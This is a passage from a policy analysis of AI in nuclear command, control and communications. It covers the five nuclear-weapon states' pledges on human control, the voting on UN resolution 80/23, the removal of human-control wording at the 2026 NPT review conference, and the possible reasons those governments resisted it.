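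A person still makes the decision and people carry out the order, so the government has kept its promise to maintain human control over the decision. It can argue that it has kept the wider Western promise too, since officers took part in informing the leader. That promise requires people to be involved, but not to have the time, the training or an independent source of data to find the machine's mistake. A second warning system would be little help if it used the same faulty data.

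AI could also make this situation safer. Faster processing might give the leader twelve minutes instead of eight, and software could flag that the radar and satellite data disagree. Shah is more worried about the opposite effect. He argues that AI already in use for intelligence and decision support shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, weakens confidence that messages are genuine and creates pressure to automate. Which effect is stronger depends on how a state builds and tests its systems, which no pledge by the five addresses.

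The danger also depends on how quickly a state plans to fire. Britain keeps its submarines at several days' notice, which the UK government says allows more time for a decision. A British prime minister would have less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning than the leader of a state that plans to launch on warning. China is developing the ability to launch on warning, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it is improving early warning, command and control, and rapid response. China's promise covers only the last step of a process it is trying to speed up.

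The usual terms for human control leave much unresolved. Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. Both terms describe control of a weapon, but neither covers how a leader comes to believe that an attack is under way. Some experts prefer "meaningful human control", but SIPRI notes that academics still debate what it means. SIPRI also points out that the United States promises human "control" over nuclear decisions but prefers human "judgement" for conventional force. A sensor network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces could fall under either standard.

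Other governments have begun to ask about the earlier stages. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and control systems. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

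### Proposals for work among the five

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) compared the five states' approaches and recommended that they quickly agree a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into these systems, to last until they had agreed a way of assessing the risks of different kinds of model. For less risky models, it recommended that governments talk bilaterally about keeping human control while outside experts worked on technical questions, such as how to make human oversight effective. The US State Department supported the project that produced the study. According to the Arms Control Association, by July 2026 the states still had no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, so they had adopted neither the moratorium nor a shared way of assessing risk.

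Shah's proposal of April 2026 would require less of the five at the start. They would add technologists to their delegations, since diplomats who know nuclear doctrine may not be able to explain how often a warning system is wrong. They would also hold structured discussions on AI over the next NPT review cycle, perhaps in a dedicated working group. They would begin by building a shared account of how AI changes a crisis, and then set minimum standards, including for meaningful human control. Shah thinks many of the technical tools for managing these risks already exist, and that states could adopt them without first reaching a broad political agreement.

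Britain was the obvious country to put AI in nuclear command on the five's agenda. At a parliamentary meeting in March 2026, summarised by British Pugwash (2026), a speaker suggested that Britain support work on AI and human control over nuclear operations. No public evidence shows that Britain proposed such work to the other four. The working group that the United States proposed to the other nuclear-weapon states that spring was about nuclear testing.

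Russia would be hard to persuade. Strategic Simplicity interprets Russia's 2026 report as a clear refusal to pursue new risk reduction measures through the group of nuclear-weapon states. Russia has also opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it says, the term has no clear definition in international law. It would therefore object to both the forum and the wording of Shah's minimum standards. The opening discussion might be easier, since Russia had recently become more willing to talk about specific risk reduction tools.

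Technical talks would also be difficult, whoever took part, because an official who explained exactly how a warning system fails would be telling an adversary how to deceive it. The five could avoid this by working from a hypothetical case and comparing procedures, such as how many independent sources must confirm an attack before anyone briefs the leader. They could also share general rules for testing software but not the test results.

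Perry World House is more hopeful than the record of the P5 process would suggest. It argues that states may agree more easily on issues where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on many other questions about either. In November 2026 it began a project to identify measures that Beijing and Washington might accept. The project would start with these two governments, which have already agreed on a sentence about human control, and then consider the views of the other nuclear powers.

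## How the five resisted NPT wording on AI, and why

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states voted against the resolution, and China declined to support it. Less than six months later, similar wording disappeared from the draft final document of the NPT review conference. All five governments say that people will control nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. They disagree with most other states about how much that promise should cover and who may hold them to it.

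### Resolution 80/23

Mexico began consultations on the text in July 2025 and submitted it to the First Committee with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The first paragraph of the adopted version, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Despite this demand, the resolution is a recommendation and is not legally binding.

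The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to report to "relevant forums", voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, on how they carry out those policies. The third paragraph asks treaty meetings, which would include those of the NPT, to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures. The fourth put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. An agenda item does not oblige anyone to propose a new text, and it is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on one.

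The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China abstained in committee and did not vote against the draft in the Assembly.

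The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. One, in the preamble, warns that AI systems can malfunction, be hacked or "produce hallucinations", with catastrophic results. The other is the agenda item. The United Nations roll call shows that no nuclear-armed state voted for the draft as a whole:

| State | Whole draft | Warning about AI's flaws | Agenda item for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
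| France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States, Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Abstained | In favour | Abstained |

All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained on the whole draft, as did Japan and South Korea. Australia, which also relies on American protection, voted in favour. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the draft but voted to keep the subject on the agenda, although the United States wanted to drop it.

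### What the five said about their votes

France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) devotes three sentences to the draft and makes one objection, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeat their commitment to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. They do not dispute the demand for human control.

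Russia's delegate gave more reasons, according to the machine-generated transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He called it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider subject of strategic stability, and said states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such talks because the matter is extremely sensitive. He also called the draft premature, since governments do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and urged other delegations to vote against it.

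China's criticism was milder. Its delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft, as UN Transcripts records, but thought some paragraphs overstated the risks of military AI. He also complained that the draft touched on sensitive matters such as NC3 and neglected the concerns of nuclear-weapon states in particular.

Mexico had tried to meet such concerns with a draft that created no new body and cost nothing. The preamble took note of the pledges that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made. Egypt voted for the draft but regretted how much the sponsors had given up. Its delegate complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

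The United States made a broader objection to a separate resolution on military AI in general, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote on NC3 as consistent with the same outlook, which it links to President Trump's call to win a race for dominance in AI. That may help explain the American vote, but it does not explain the British and French ones, since neither country opposed the general resolution or abstained when the Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5, with five abstentions.

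### The 2026 review conference

The General Assembly decides by majority, so the nuclear-armed states could not block resolution 80/23. The NPT review conference, held from 27 April to 22 May 2026, needed consensus, so any one state could keep a sentence out by objecting to it.

Delegations worked from a "zero draft" of 6 May, the first full text, and then from three revisions. Rev. 2 included the words "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". Rev. 3 dropped them and kept only a general mention of emerging technologies. It also moved the 2022 sentence on nuclear war to its first operative paragraph. The five had already agreed on that sentence, and each had found a way to reconcile it with its own doctrine, but they had done neither for the wording on human control.

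Commentators say Russia was the state that opposed the wording, arguing that it was unnecessary. This is plausible, because Russia had voted against the General Assembly text and objects to "meaningful human control" in international agreements. Its national report to the conference had also just affirmed strict control by the country's leaders, so it may well have seen no need for a further statement.

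The positions of the other four are harder to establish, because once Russia objected, they had no need to reveal whether they shared its objection. The United States, France and China had each repeated a pledge on human control in their national reports for the conference, and Britain had not withdrawn its own, but this doesn't show that they would have accepted the wording of Rev. 2. Three of the four had voted against a General Assembly resolution whose preamble noted their own pledges.

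The conference failed because of a dispute over Iran, not the wording on AI. Settling that dispute would not have produced a promise of human control, because the text before the parties contained none. They might still have rejected the text, since several states were ready to block agreement for other reasons.

The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states that includes Brazil, Egypt, New Zealand and South Africa, objected to the final draft's use of "strategic risk reduction", the five's preferred term. The draft also left out a specific limit on what machines may do, so these states lost on both points.

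### Testing the reasons

The reasons governments have given are easier to test than those outsiders attribute to them. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly offered only one, a complaint about how the resolution treats AI's benefits. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits for verifying disarmament but not for early warning or communications. India, which abstained, also thought AI could improve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But Australia and Switzerland made much the same criticism and still voted in favour. The complaint also has little bearing on a short sentence about human control in an NPT document, because a government can believe AI will improve its warning systems and still promise to keep people in charge of them.

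Russia's point about definitions is partly right. Switzerland, which supported the text, also thought it did not explain what human control means for nuclear weapons. But the third paragraph asked governments to develop common understandings, and Russia voted against even returning to the subject a year later. If governments refuse to discuss a term until they agree on its meaning, they are unlikely ever to agree. Russia also refers to human control without defining it when it describes its own practice.

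#### Existing pledges are enough

Commentators attribute this argument to Russia. The three Western governments came close to making it when they rejected the resolution but repeated their own commitment. It would be a better reason for indifference than for opposition, since a government loses little by agreeing to something it already does.

The existing pledges also differ in scope, and any government can reword its own, as the United States did in May 2026. A common text would not stop a government from changing its position, but it would make the change easier for others to see. Diplomats had similarly objected that the 2022 sentence was self-evident, but the five leaders adopted it.

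#### The wording covers too much

China objected to the mention of NC3 because the subject is sensitive. The rest of the argument given here is an inference. Much NC3 equipment has to act faster than people can. For example, a network that loses a relay station may switch to another in a fraction of a second, before an operator could approve the change. A cautious official could ask whether such automatic switching would breach a promise of "human control and oversight" over the whole system.

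Human oversight can mean that people design and test the software, monitor it and can override it, without approving each action. Governments could clarify the term by listing the functions that always need a person's approval, such as confirming an attack or sending an order to fire. They could also use the narrower sentence that Biden and Xi agreed in 2024, though it would leave out the stages before the decision to use nuclear weapons.

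The argument is more convincing from China than from Britain, France or the United States. Those three have already promised human involvement in informing a decision as well as in carrying it out. Britain's pledge says that human political control is maintained "at all times", the same phrase as in Rev. 2.

#### Nobody could check compliance

One possible reason for the resistance is that human control of a warning system would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to see the system's software, its data sources and the point at which it raises an alarm. An adversary with the same information could work out how to fool it. The government could also change the software the day after the inspectors left. None of the five gave this reason when explaining its vote, although Russia and China both stressed how sensitive these systems are.

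Neither the resolution nor a final document would have required inspections, so the difficulty of verification is a less serious objection here than it would be to a treaty that depends on them. The resolution asked for published policies and voluntary information, with an explicit exception for national security. The five already make promises that others cannot check, including their statement that none of their missiles are aimed at anyone. A pledge on human control would be about as hard to verify. Other governments should therefore expect little from it and not rely on it much in a crisis, but that is hardly a reason to delete the sentence.

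#### The sentence would become a yardstick

Another inferred reason is that non-nuclear states treat the commitments in a final document as a standard for judging whether the five are meeting their obligations, above all under Article VI. If the five had accepted the wording in 2026, Mexico or Egypt could have asked each of them at the next conference what it had done to keep people in control, and complained if the answer was vague. A government that makes a pledge in its own national report can choose the wording and decide when to drop it.

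This reason fits the record better than the other inferred ones. Four of the five voted against the paragraph that only kept the subject on the General Assembly's agenda, which is hard to explain as a dispute over wording. At the review conference the five also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, as Flatoff and Kimball reported. But a more ordinary explanation for the American vote on the agenda is that Washington wants fewer resolutions to come back every year. Human control is also not disarmament, so the five could have accepted the sentence while insisting that it added nothing to Article VI. Many non-nuclear states would have agreed, because they do not want risk reduction to count as disarmament either.

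#### The NPT is the wrong place

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty, so an NPT text would not commit them. Russia made the related point that countries with nuclear weapons should lead the discussion. A false alarm in South Asia would be just as dangerous as one in Europe, and the five could reasonably want their neighbours and rivals to accept the same limits.

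But the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT all had a vote on resolution 80/23, and the five did not support it either. The five have also accepted many NPT commitments that do not apply to the other four. The P5 process is small and private, so it would suit governments that find the subject too sensitive for a large conference, but there is no public sign that the five have discussed it there.

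#### The promise is worth keeping for a trade

A government might hold back its agreement in order to get something for it. China's behaviour in 2024 is consistent with this. It declined to endorse the Seoul text in September, then gave Biden a narrower promise in November, at a presidential meeting where the concession would attract more attention. But none of the five has described human control as a bargaining chip, and nobody has identified what Russia would want in return. If Russia is bargaining, it has also weakened its position by publishing a strong statement on human control in its 2026 report without asking for anything.

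Some of the resistance may have little to do with AI. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry among the powers, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The votes support the last point most clearly. Russia and the three Western powers agree on very little about nuclear weapons, yet they voted the same way on a text that a group of non-nuclear states had written for them.

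### The call from the ban-treaty states

The most recent demand came from the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended on 4 December 2026. The treaty, in force since January 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright for the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state attended the conference. The 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early warning as well as in command and control.

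Another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty took part, and 46 more came as observers, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers despite their boycott. Her examples were Britain's new inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's wider compensation law for people harmed by nuclear explosions. She cited no movement on AI. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had told the First Committee a year earlier that the ban treaty does not change their legal obligations.
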